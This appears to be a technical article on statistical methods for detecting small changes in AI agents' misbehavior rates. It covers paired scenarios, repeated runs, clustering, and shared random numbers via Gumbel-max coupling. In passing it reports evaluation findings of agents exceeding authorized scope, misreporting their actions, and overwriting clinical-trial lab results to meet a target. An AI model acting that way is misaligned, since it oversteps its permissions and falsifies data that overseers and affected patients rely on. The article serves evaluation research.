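# Paired Designs and Common Random Numbers in Behavioral Evaluations of AI Agents

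## Why small changes in behavior are expensive to detect

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search files, run code, call other software and write messages, in repeated steps until the task ends. A behavioral evaluation places an agent in constructed test situations and counts how often it does something its developers want to know about, such as exceeding its permissions or misreporting its own work. Developers often want to know whether a new version behaves worse than the one it would replace. Paired designs and common random numbers are statistical methods for finding out with fewer tests. In a paired design, both versions face matched conditions and the evaluator studies the difference within each match. With common random numbers, both versions also receive the same random inputs, so the random variation they share cancels when one result is subtracted from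 the other. Simulation analysts have long compared queues and other random systems this way, but the idea is newer for language-model agents, and few people have tested it on long tasks.

A scenario is one test situation, with its prompt, tools, files and simulated people. A run is one attempt by an agent at one scenario, from the first prompt to the final outcome. The behavior rate is the probability that a run shows the behavior of interest, averaged over scenarios. An arm is one of the versions being compared.

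Suppose an evaluation forbids an agent to delete files outside its project folder, but the agent does so in 5% of runs before an update and 7% after. Shifts like this can decide whether a model is released. *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

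An evaluator who runs each version of the file-deleting agent 100 times should expect about five violations from the old version and seven from the new one. But the counts vary so much by chance that the new version, which is worse, will show fewer violations than the old one in more than a fifth of such comparisons.

### Where the randomness enters

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, its context, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

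p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The chance of a denial drops to 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2. If denial were the forbidden action, changing the temperature alone would move the behavior rate far more than the update in the running example does, so an evaluator has to hold the temperature fixed across arms.

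To pick a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a pseudorandom number, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. In the toy example, any draw below 0.637 gives a lookup and any draw above 0.981 gives a denial. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm whose whole sequence of numbers is determined by one starting number, the seed. With the same model, context, settings and seed, on hardware that computes identically, the software produces the same tokens. Software can instead always take the likeliest token, which developers call greedy decoding. This removes the sampling noise but also changes the behavior under test. An agent that deletes files in 5% of sampled runs may do so in none of its greedy runs, or in far more than 5% of them.

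The agent program runs the model in a loop. It parses the model's output into an action, such as a search or a file edit, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Because each result feeds into the next call, one different token early on can lead to a different tool call, a different result and eventually an entirely different run. A run with dozens of model calls has thousands of places where this can happen.

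Token sampling is the most visible source of chance, but there are others. The serving hardware processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the arithmetic is rounded, which slightly shifts the probabilities before any token is sampled. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually cannot remove this variation when the model runs on a company's managed service. Tools can also behave differently between runs because web pages change, databases update, time passes, and a request that times out once may succeed the next time. Many evaluations also include a simulated user, commonly a second language model that samples its own replies. Finally, a judge, often another model, decides from the record of the run whether the forbidden action took place, and it may decide differently when given the same record twice.

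The agent's score also depends on which scenarios the evaluator chose. An evaluator who wrote 200 test situations could have written 200 other, equally reasonable ones, and the agent would have scored somewhat differently on them even if its runs were perfectly repeatable.

### What two independent groups cost

A run scores 1 if the agent deletes a forbidden file and 0 if it does not. The variance of the score is its average squared distance from the mean, which equals p(1 − p) when the probability of scoring 1 is p. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the old version and 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651 for the new one. Averaging the scores of n independent runs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true one.

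When the two arms are independent, the variances of their estimated rates add up. With 500 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.0475 + 0.0651)/500, or 1.5 percentage points. The evaluator hopes to detect a difference of only 2 points.

A test's significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when the versions do not differ. At the conventional 5% level, evaluators report a difference only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Power is the chance of reporting a difference when one of a given size exists, and experimenters commonly aim for 80%. With 500 runs per arm, the observed difference must exceed 2.9 points to be significant, and the power to detect a true 2-point shift is about 27%. A significant increase from such a test would also overstate a true 2-point increase, because only observed increases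 above 2.9 points are significant.

The required number of runs follows from these definitions. Observed differences scatter around the true difference in a bell curve. For 80% of that curve to lie beyond the cutoff, the true difference must sit 0.84 standard errors past it, so 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away from zero. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample size for each arm:

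n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the running example, this is about 7.85 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or 2,210 runs per arm and 4,420 in all. An evaluator who only wants to test whether the new version is worse, and who commits to that before seeing the results, can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and needs only 1,741 runs per arm.

The difference enters the formula squared, and that is where the expense comes from. With the old rate held at 5%:

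| Rate after the update | Difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4 points | 635 |
| 7% | 2 points | 2,210 |
| 6% | 1 point | 8,155 |
| 5.5% | 0.5 points | 31,231 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The factor is slightly less than four because the new rate falls closer to 5% each time, and rarer outcomes have a smaller variance.

Existing test sets are small by this measure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has fewer than 100. With 100 runs per arm, the formula gives 80% power only if the violation rate rises from 5% to roughly 17%. Tests of ability have the same problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by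 about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, and many of the differences in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are too small to be significant given the report's own error margins.

### The variance of a difference

The 2,210 figure rests on an assumption that an evaluator is free to drop, namely that the arms have nothing to do with each other. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together: it is the average product of their distances from their respective means, positive when both tend to be high at the same time and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For outcomes A and B from two arms,

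Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Independent groups have zero covariance, so the last term is zero. Suppose the evaluator instead matches each run of the old version with a run of the new one, and the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference drops from 0.1126 to about 0.057, and the evaluator needs 1,119 matched pairs instead of 2,210 independent runs per arm. A negative correlation increases the variance. At a correlation of −0.2, the evaluator would need 2,646 pairs, more than the number of runs per arm needed without matching.

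Simulation analysts most often use three techniques to reduce the variance of a comparison. Common random numbers raise the covariance between the arms by giving both the same random inputs. Antithetic variates work within a single arm, where the analyst draws runs in pairs that tend to err in opposite directions. If the correlation within a pair is ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ) times what the same number of independent runs would give, so it is lower when ρ is negative. Control variates use a measured quantity whose true average the analyst already knows, and subtract from each outcome the part of its random variation that this quantity predicts.

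The textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* explains that these methods, used properly, shrink the variance of the estimate without changing the variability of the process, so the agent itself becomes no more predictable. The chapter also warns that common random numbers increase the variance of the estimate when the correlation they produce is negative, and that the effort of setting up a more complicated sampling scheme can be a drawback. That effort matters for agents because their random inputs are spread across models, tools and simulated people.

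### Noise within scenarios and between them

How much there is to gain depends on where the variance comes from. Within-scenario noise is the variation between repeated runs of one agent on one scenario. Between-scenario noise is the variation due to which scenarios the evaluator happened to choose. Wang calls them prediction noise and data noise. The law of total variance states that they add up exactly:

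Var(A) = Var over scenarios of (the average of A on a scenario) + average over scenarios of (the variance of A on a scenario)

The first term on the right is the between-scenario part and the second is the within-scenario part. Three imaginary agents, all with a 5% violation rate, show how differently the same total can split:

- The first agent deletes forbidden files with probability 5% in every scenario. Its variance of 0.0475 is all within-scenario noise.
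- The second always deletes them in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest. Its variance is again 0.0475, all of it between scenarios.
- The third has a 50% chance of deleting them in one scenario out of ten, and never does so elsewhere. Its variance splits into 0.025 within scenarios and 0.0225 between them.

An evaluator who runs each agent once per scenario cannot tell the three apart. Their differences matter when scenarios are repeated, because repetition averages out only the within-scenario variation. If the evaluator runs the third agent 22 times on each of 100 scenarios, the standard error of its estimated rate is 1.54 points. Spreading the same 2,200 runs over 2,200 different scenarios would lower it to 0.46 points, while running each of the 100 scenarios 1,000 times would lower it only to 1.50. The baseline of 2,210 runs per arm therefore assumes that every run uses a new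 scenario or that scenarios barely differ. An evaluator with only 100 scenarios may get a much less precise estimate than the formula implies.

Between-scenario noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the same test never reveals it. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every repetition would reproduce the 2-point lead, but the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 across possible sets of 100 questions, so the lead is weak evidence about which model is better in general. This noise doesn't matter if the evaluator cares only about those exact questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. But developers usually use the scenarios in a safety evaluation to predict how the agent will behave in situations that nobody has written down.

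The same law applies to the difference between two versions:

Var(A − B) = Var over scenarios of (the average of A − B on a scenario) + average over scenarios of (the variance of A − B on a scenario)

When both arms face the same scenarios, the between-scenario part of the variance reflects only how much the update's effect varies between scenarios, not how tempting each scenario is. For two similar versions, that part may be much smaller. In the paired comparisons Wang measured, the within-scenario part was typically larger than the between-scenario part, but all of those data come from tests of correctness, and the split could well be different for rare misbehavior.

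## Running both versions on the same scenarios

The simplest paired design gives both versions the same list of scenarios. The evaluator runs each version once on every scenario, subtracts the old version's score from the new one's, and averages the differences. In the file-deletion example, a difference is 1 if only the new version deleted a forbidden file, −1 if only the old version did, and 0 if both or neither did. The average is still just the gap between the two violation rates. Pairing changes the standard error, which now comes from the spread of the differences:

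SE = √(variance of the differences / number of scenarios)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this analysis for language models before most of the work described here. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and recommends comparing models on question-level differences instead of on two separate averages. Most developers already run every model on the same questions, so the gain costs them only a different calculation. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper, calls it a "free" reduction in variance and puts the correlation between frontier models' question scores at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests. When two models' scores have equal variances, the proportional saving equals the correlation, so pairing would cut the variance by 30% to 70% on those tests. (One of Miller's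 worked examples puts the saving at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

Sharing scenarios doesn't correct for other differences between the arms. If the evaluator takes the old version's results from an archive, and the judge model or a tool has changed since, the measured difference includes the effect of that change, and more scenarios will not remove it. It is safer to run both arms in the same period with the same judge.

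### What cancels and what stays

Some scenarios provoke file deletion more than others. An agent that has run out of disk space, with a huge old backup sitting just outside its project folder, has a reason to break the rule that an agent fixing a typo does not. Write a for the old version's violation rate on a particular scenario and b for the new version's. The two runs on that scenario use separate random draws, so once the scenario is fixed, the outcome of one run carries no information about the other. All the covariance between single-run outcomes A and B therefore comes from the scenario-level rates:

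Cov(A, B) = Cov over scenarios of (a, b)

Suppose the old version's rate has a variance of 0.010 across scenarios and the new version's has a variance of 0.012. The remaining 0.0906 of the 0.1126 total is within-scenario noise. We also assume that the effect of the update, b − a, has a variance of 0.0016, so it typically differs from its average of 2 points by about 4 points.

| | Different scenarios for each arm | Same scenarios for both |
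|---|---|---|
| Between-scenario variance | 0.0220 | 0.0016 |
| Within-scenario variance | 0.0906 | 0.0906 |
| Total | 0.1126 | 0.0922 |
| Runs per arm | 2,210 | 1,810 |

Pairing removes 93% of the between-scenario variance but none of the within-scenario variance, so the required sample size falls by only 18%. Even if the update had the same effect in every scenario, the evaluator would need about 1,780 pairs. To need fewer, the evaluator would have to reduce the within-scenario variance, either by averaging repeated runs or by using the same random numbers, as well as the same scenarios, for both versions.

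The saving is small because a violation is unlikely on any one run, even in a tempting scenario. If each version violates the rule 20% of the time in a scenario, two independent runs will both violate it 4% of the time, and exactly one will do so 32% of the time, even though the versions have the same violation rate. Over all scenarios in the example, both versions violate the rule in about 1.4% of pairs, only the old version in 3.6%, and only the new one in 5.6%. The two versions' violation rates have a correlation of 0.93 across scenarios, but their single-run outcomes have a correlation of only 0.18.

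Pairing can greatly reduce variance even when violations are rare. For the earlier imaginary agent that always deletes files in one scenario out of 20, pairing can remove nearly all the variance. But at a 5% violation rate, a reduction that large requires almost all the violations to come from scenarios where the agent misbehaves nearly every time.

The variances above are assumptions, though one measurement suggests they are in a plausible range. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test for tool-using assistants. The model succeeded in 6.6% of attempts, making success about as rare as file deletion in our example. Differences between questions made up 30% of the variance, compared with about 20% under our assumptions. With a 30% share and the same effect variance,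 the evaluator would need about 1,570 pairs. On the two easier levels of GAIA, where GPT-4o succeeded about 23% of the time, the shares were 56% and 66%. However, rare misconduct may be distributed across scenarios quite differently from rare successes across hard questions.

### Pairing in a test of misconduct

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses a paired design. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent with a command line is under pressure to hit a performance target and can do so by breaking a rule. In one, an agent that needed 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial found only 30 and overwrote the lab results of the other 25 in the database. Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that demands that the agent hit the target and one that only makes hitting it attractive. A panel of models judged the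 runs.

For nine product families, Li and colleagues ran an older and a newer model on the same scenarios. They estimated the uncertainty in the difference with a bootstrap, drawing 40 scenarios from the list at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both models' misconduct rates on that draw. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. Because both models always face the same draw, an unusually provoking set raises both rates, and most of that effect cancels in the difference. GPT-5.1 misbehaved in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, an increase of 14.9 points, with a paired 95% interval of 4.9 to 26.2 points.

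Li and colleagues also show how separate error bars can mislead. The interval for Grok-4.20 runs from 48.7% to 76.2% and the one for Qwen3.6-27B from 30.0% to 57.5%. They overlap, but the paired interval for the difference, 5.2 to 32.9 points, is well above zero. Overlap is a poor test even for independent samples. A fairer check is to combine the two published intervals as if the models had faced different scenarios, which gives a range of roughly −0.3 to 38.5 points for the difference. By this calculation, pairing cut the variance of the comparison by about half for Grok and Qwen, and by about a fifth for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and GPT-5.5.

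These savings are larger than the 18% in the worked example, probably because misconduct was common, with rates from 21% to 63% across the four models. But 40 scenarios is still very few. In seven of the nine families, the paired interval for the change in misconduct rate included zero, even for a drop of 11.8 points in one of them. A 2-point shift would have been undetectable. Li and colleagues also ran each wording only once per model, at temperature 0, so their data cannot be used to separate within-scenario noise from differences between scenarios.

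### How large the two kinds of noise are

Wang offers much more data on that split, though from tests of ability. The method, which Wang calls all-pairs comparison, uses the question-level results of many models on one test. Wang calculates the variance of the paired difference for every possible pair of models, and splits it into its two parts wherever the models answered each question several times. The study covers more than 100,000 pairs.

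An average over five answers still contains a fifth of the within-question noise, and a naive calculation counts this as variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, estimates of between-question variation that included this noise were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Estimating the leftover noise and subtracting it corrects for this.

On most tests, Wang found that the paired variance with one answer per question was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This equals the variance of one model's score alone and is half the variance from two independent groups. Wang explains the pattern by assuming that two similar models have the same accuracy on each question, and that these accuracies follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so most questions are answered almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. If rare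 violations followed this pattern too, the file-deletion comparison would need about 1,100 pairs instead of 1,810.

The within-question noise, which comes from sampling answers, was usually the larger part. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling answers. The balance depends on temperature, though. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from sampling answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

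When both parts are substantial, pairing and averaging work much better together than either does alone. Wang's 11-point figure for HumanEval is the first row of a fuller comparison:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
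| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

An evaluator who does only one of them soon runs into the noise that it cannot touch.

Wang's second example is closer to comparing two versions of an agent. It follows two training runs that started from the same model and were tested during training on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for agents to fix. The two runs could not be told apart when treated as independent groups. A paired analysis with one attempt per bug gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, short of the usual 1.96. Averaging each bug's results over five consecutive checkpoints, or saved stages of training, raised it to 3.5. This is close to what theory predicts: Wang estimates that the between-bug standard error was about a sixth of the sampling standard error, and at that ratio five independent repeats should raise 1.7 to about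 3.6. However, the five checkpoints are slightly different models, and an evaluator with two finished versions would have to rerun each of them instead.

Further training of a similar kind tends to affect ability on many questions at once, but a safety update's effect on rare misbehavior could vary a lot between scenarios. For example, the update might stop an agent from deleting backups but make it more careless with log files. Neither pairing nor repeats can cancel that variation.

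Some evidence suggests that safety behavior also varies when the same prompt is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 settings. These were single replies, however, and agents on long tasks have many more chances to diverge. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

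### Averaging over repeats

If the evaluator runs each version K times per scenario and averages, the within-scenario variance shrinks by a factor of K. Miller's sample-size formula, which allows a different number of repeats for each model, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of scenarios, ω² is the variance of the update's effect across scenarios, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the two versions' within-scenario variances. In the running example, ω² is 0.0016, σ₁² is 0.0375, and σ₂² is 0.0531.

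| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios needed | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,810 | 1,810 |
| 5 | 387 | 1,935 |
| 10 | 210 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 67 | 3,350 |

Repeating runs on each scenario reduces the number of scenarios needed but not the total number of runs, as Mustahsan and colleagues also show. This is useful because somebody has to write and check each scenario. An evaluator with only 210 good scenarios can still detect the 2-point shift by running each version ten times on each one. Without pairing, ten repeats would require 610 scenarios per arm. The best number of repeats depends on what scenarios and runs cost, which the worked design covers later.

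The evaluator must average the runs within each scenario and then compute the standard error from the scenario averages. Treating 2,100 runs on 210 scenarios as 2,100 independent observations is wrong, because runs of the same scenario share its peculiarities.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives a between-question variance of 1/12. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the sampling noise, but the model is then always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. This triples the between-question variance to 1/4, and repeating each question cannot reduce that variance.

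Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove sampling noise when evaluating agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified tasks, running each agent configuration through the whole set ten times. A configuration's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied between passes at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered one agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

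Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical noise they observed, each agent needs nine passes through the 500 bugs, or 4,500 attempts, to detect a 2-point improvement. Their calculation accounts only for noise between passes, so it applies to those 500 bugs and not to similar ones.

### Paraphrases are not new scenarios

If a language model rewrites each scenario ten times, the versions behave more like repeats than like independent scenarios. Ten versions of the disk-space story, with different file names and a differently worded request, form a cluster because they share most of what makes the story tempting. An evaluator who expands 200 scenarios to 2,000 this way therefore can't assume that they meet the requirement of 1,810 pairs.

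Using scores of Anthropic models, Miller measured how much treating related questions as independent understates the standard error. MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems that each appear in several languages. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points. The clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores on questions from the same problem, was 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

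Pairing reduces this problem because subtracting one version's score from the other's also cancels much of what the paraphrases share. Suppose ten paraphrases have exactly the same violation rates as their parent scenario. With the variances assumed above, an evaluator who treats them as independent will understate the standard error of the new version's own violation rate by almost 40%, but that of the paired difference by only 7%. If the update's effect varied more between scenarios, with a variance of 0.010 instead of 0.0016, the understatement for the paired difference would be 27%. The evaluator won't know the effect variance in advance, so it makes sense to always cluster the paired differences by parent scenario. If the paraphrases are in fact independent, the clustered standard error will be close to the ordinary one.

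Li and colleagues ran both of their wordings on the same scenarios and kept each scenario's two versions together in every bootstrap draw. GPT-5.5 got the same verdict on both wordings in 35 of the 40 scenarios, whereas independent outcomes at the same rates would have matched in about 26 or 27. Changing the story can matter far more than changing the wording. In two of their scenarios, the agent had to pass nearly the same statistical check, once for a journal submission and once for a grant renewal. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of the journal runs and 4.5% of the grant runs.

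The same caution applies when an evaluator searches the data for differences before testing them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of paired responses to propose ways a modified model differs from the original, and a second set to check the proposals. All responses to any one prompt stay in the same set, because otherwise a quirk of that prompt could suggest a difference and then appear to confirm it.

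## Sharing random numbers when models choose tokens

After pairing by scenario, the file-deletion comparison still has a variance of 0.0922, nearly all of it from noise within scenarios. Sharing random numbers between the two versions can reduce that noise without extra runs. If a random draw leads the old version to delete a file, the same draw should usually lead the new version to delete it too, which makes the difference zero.

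A coupling is any rule for drawing two random outcomes together that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. Independent sampling is a coupling with zero covariance within a scenario. Other couplings of the same two models can give much higher covariances, depending on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

### One random number per step

Inverse-transform sampling, the method described earlier, lays the probabilities end to end and takes the token whose stretch contains the draw. Suppose at some step both versions choose among three tokens, which begin the commands to keep, move or delete a file. The old version gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new version gives them 50%, 35% and 15%.

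| Token | Stretch in the old version | Stretch in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.50 |
| move | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| delete | 0.90 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

If both versions get the same draw, both delete the file at 0.95 and both move it at 0.70, but at 0.87 the old version moves it and the new one deletes it. The overlaps between matching stretches add up to 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10, so the versions choose the same action 85% of the time. With separate draws, they would do so 42% of the time.

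The result depends on the order of the tokens. If the software lists "delete" before "move", the stretch for "delete" runs from 0.60 to 0.70 in the old version and from 0.50 to 0.65 in the new one. The versions still agree on 85% of draws, but both delete on only 5% instead of 10%. A draw of 0.67 now makes the old version delete the file and the new version move it, even though the update made deletion more likely.

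*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) notes that inverse-transform sampling gives the lowest possible variance when the scores only rise along the list of outcomes. This is why the first ordering, with "delete" at the end, works so well for counting deletions. But nobody can sort a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens by where each one will lead an agent. A small change in the probability of an early token also shifts every stretch after it. If a token has a probability of 0.5% and its stretch moves by one percentage point, the old and new stretches no longer overlap.

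### One random number per token

Gumbel-max sampling avoids the ordering problem by giving every token in the vocabulary its own random number. At each step the software

1. draws a number u(i) between 0 and 1 for every token i,
2. converts it to g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)), which follows a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and
3. picks the token with the largest value of ln p(i) + g(i).

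This picks each token i with probability exactly p(i). *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) uses an equivalent rule that makes the reason easier to see. The rule picks the token with the smallest value of −ln u(i)/p(i). Each value behaves like a random waiting time with rate p(i), and the chance that a token has the shortest wait is proportional to its rate.

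To couple two versions, the evaluator gives both the same u(i) for every token. Here is one such draw for the three tokens:

| Token | u | g | Old version: ln p + g | New version: ln p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0.30 | −0.19 | **−0.70** | −0.88 |
| move | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.84 | −0.68 |
| delete | 0.80 | 1.50 | −0.80 | **−0.40** |

The old version keeps the file and the new one deletes it. If the number for "delete" had been 0.85 instead of 0.80, both would have deleted it.

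With p for the old probabilities and q for the new ones, the chance that both versions pick token i is

1 / Σ max(p(j)/p(i), q(j)/q(i))

where the sum runs over all tokens j, including i itself. For "keep" this is 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.3), or 50%. For "move" it is 29.2% and for "delete" 10%, so the versions agree 89.2% of the time, whatever order the tokens are in.

### When the update can change the choice

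Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. If the old version picks token i, the new version can pick a different token j with the same random numbers only if the update multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's, that is, if q(j)/p(j) > q(i)/p(i).

In the example, the update multiplies the probability of "keep" by 0.83, of "move" by 1.17 and of "delete" by 1.5. When the two versions share random numbers this way, the update can therefore change a "keep" to a "move" or a "delete", and a "move" to a "delete", but never the reverse. The new version deletes the file whenever the old one does. Inverse-transform sampling broke this rule at the draw of 0.67.

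If i won under the old version, then ln p(i) + g(i) was at least ln p(j) + g(j). If the update raised ln p(i) by at least as much as ln p(j), adding each change to its side preserves the inequality, so j still cannot win.

Sharing random numbers doesn't change how either version behaves on its own. The new version still receives random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, converts them by the same rule, and deletes the file 15% of the time. Sharing changes only how its outcomes are correlated with the old version's. The average difference equals the difference of the averages however the outcomes are correlated, so the evaluator is still estimating the same 2-point shift in violations. But the error bars are right only if each pair of runs uses fresh random numbers. Using one seed for every scenario would correlate the results across pairs.

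### The most that sharing can save

Over whole runs, the old version violates the rule 5% of the time and the new version 7%. Both versions can violate the rule together in at most 5% of pairs, so in at least 2% of pairs only the new version violates it. Even the best possible coupling therefore leaves 2% of pairs discordant, meaning that exactly one of the two runs contains a violation.

The squared difference is 1 in a discordant pair and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.02. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

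Var(A − B) = 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0196

With a variance of 0.0196, the sample-size formula gives 7.85 × 0.0196 / 0.0004, or about 385 pairs. Independent groups, with a variance of 0.1126, need 2,210 runs per arm. About eight of the 385 pairs would be discordant, and in all of them only the new version would break the rule.

The same calculation works for any disagreement rate:

| Coupling | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed |
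|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios, separate draws | 11.3% | 2,210 |
| Same scenarios, separate draws | 9.3% | 1,810 |
| Partly successful sharing | 6% | 1,170 |
| More successful sharing | 4% | 778 |
| Best possible | 2% | 385 |

Getting the requirement down to 385 pairs also requires that the update not lower the violation rate in any scenario. Where it does lower the rate, some pairs will be discordant in the other direction, with a violation only before the update, whatever coupling the evaluator uses. If the update's effects followed a bell curve with the 4-point standard deviation assumed earlier, at least 3.6% of pairs would be discordant and the evaluator would need about 700 pairs.

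The 2% floor is a case of a general limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

D = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

For the violation rates, D is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. For the three tokens, it is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The probability that both samples produce outcome i is at most the smaller of i's two probabilities. Adding up these minimums gives 1 − D, the highest possible probability that the samples agree. A coupling that reaches this limit is called a maximal coupling.

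Daliri and colleagues describe the standard way to build one. The old version draws a token i, and the new version copies it with probability q(i)/p(i), or always if that ratio is above 1. If the new version doesn't copy, it draws from the tokens to which it gives more probability than the old version does, in proportion to the difference. In the example, the new version copies every "move" and "delete", and five out of six "keeps". The remaining "keeps", 10% of all draws, become "move" or "delete" with equal chance. The new version then keeps 50% of files, moves 35% and deletes 15%, as it should, and the two versions agree 90% of the time.

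Gumbel-max sampling came close to that, at 89.2%. Lorberbom and colleagues show that it is a maximal coupling when there are two possible outcomes, but not always when there are three or more. They also prove that no method of turning shared random numbers into samples can be maximal for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. They instead train a sampler for the comparisons of interest, which gave lower-variance estimates than Gumbel-max in their tests.

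Daliri and colleagues prove that two samples drawn with shared Gumbel noise agree with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), so the chance of disagreement at any step is at most about twice the minimum possible. On real next-token distributions from language models, the agreement rate was often close to that of the maximal coupling.

Gumbel-max is usually the better choice for an evaluator, even though it produces slightly less agreement than a maximal coupling. A maximal coupling requires both versions' probabilities at once, so both models must be available at the same time. With Gumbel-max, the evaluator can run the old version today, store the seeds, and run the new version next month.

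However, coupling tokens well isn't the same as coupling violations well. Two versions could phrase every step differently, so that their transcripts almost never match, and still have violation rates only 2 points apart. Reaching the 385-pair limit would then require knowing in advance which random numbers lead to a violation. The evaluator controls only the draws behind each token. Once the versions pick different tokens, their contexts differ, which weakens the coupling for the rest of the run.

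### What sharing saved on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested the idea on language models. They start from the covariance formula used throughout this comparison, rearranged:

Variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance with shared draws

This formula is exact for a single question. Over a whole test set, the covariance has to be the average covariance within questions, because both designs already use the same questions. Otherwise the formula would include the variance reduction from pairing in the reduction from sharing random numbers.

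Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing lowers the variance in two settings. In the first, the models always answer with one of two single-token options, such as "true" or "false", and the sampler is counterfactually stable. Whenever the model less likely to be right answers correctly, the other one does too, so the covariance is positive. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that an evaluator in this setting could also read off the two probabilities instead of sampling. In the second setting, the models can answer with any single token, exactly one token is correct, and the sampler is Gumbel-max. Sharing then helps if the two models are similar enough, but the proof doesn't establish how similar that is. Neither result covers answers longer than one token.

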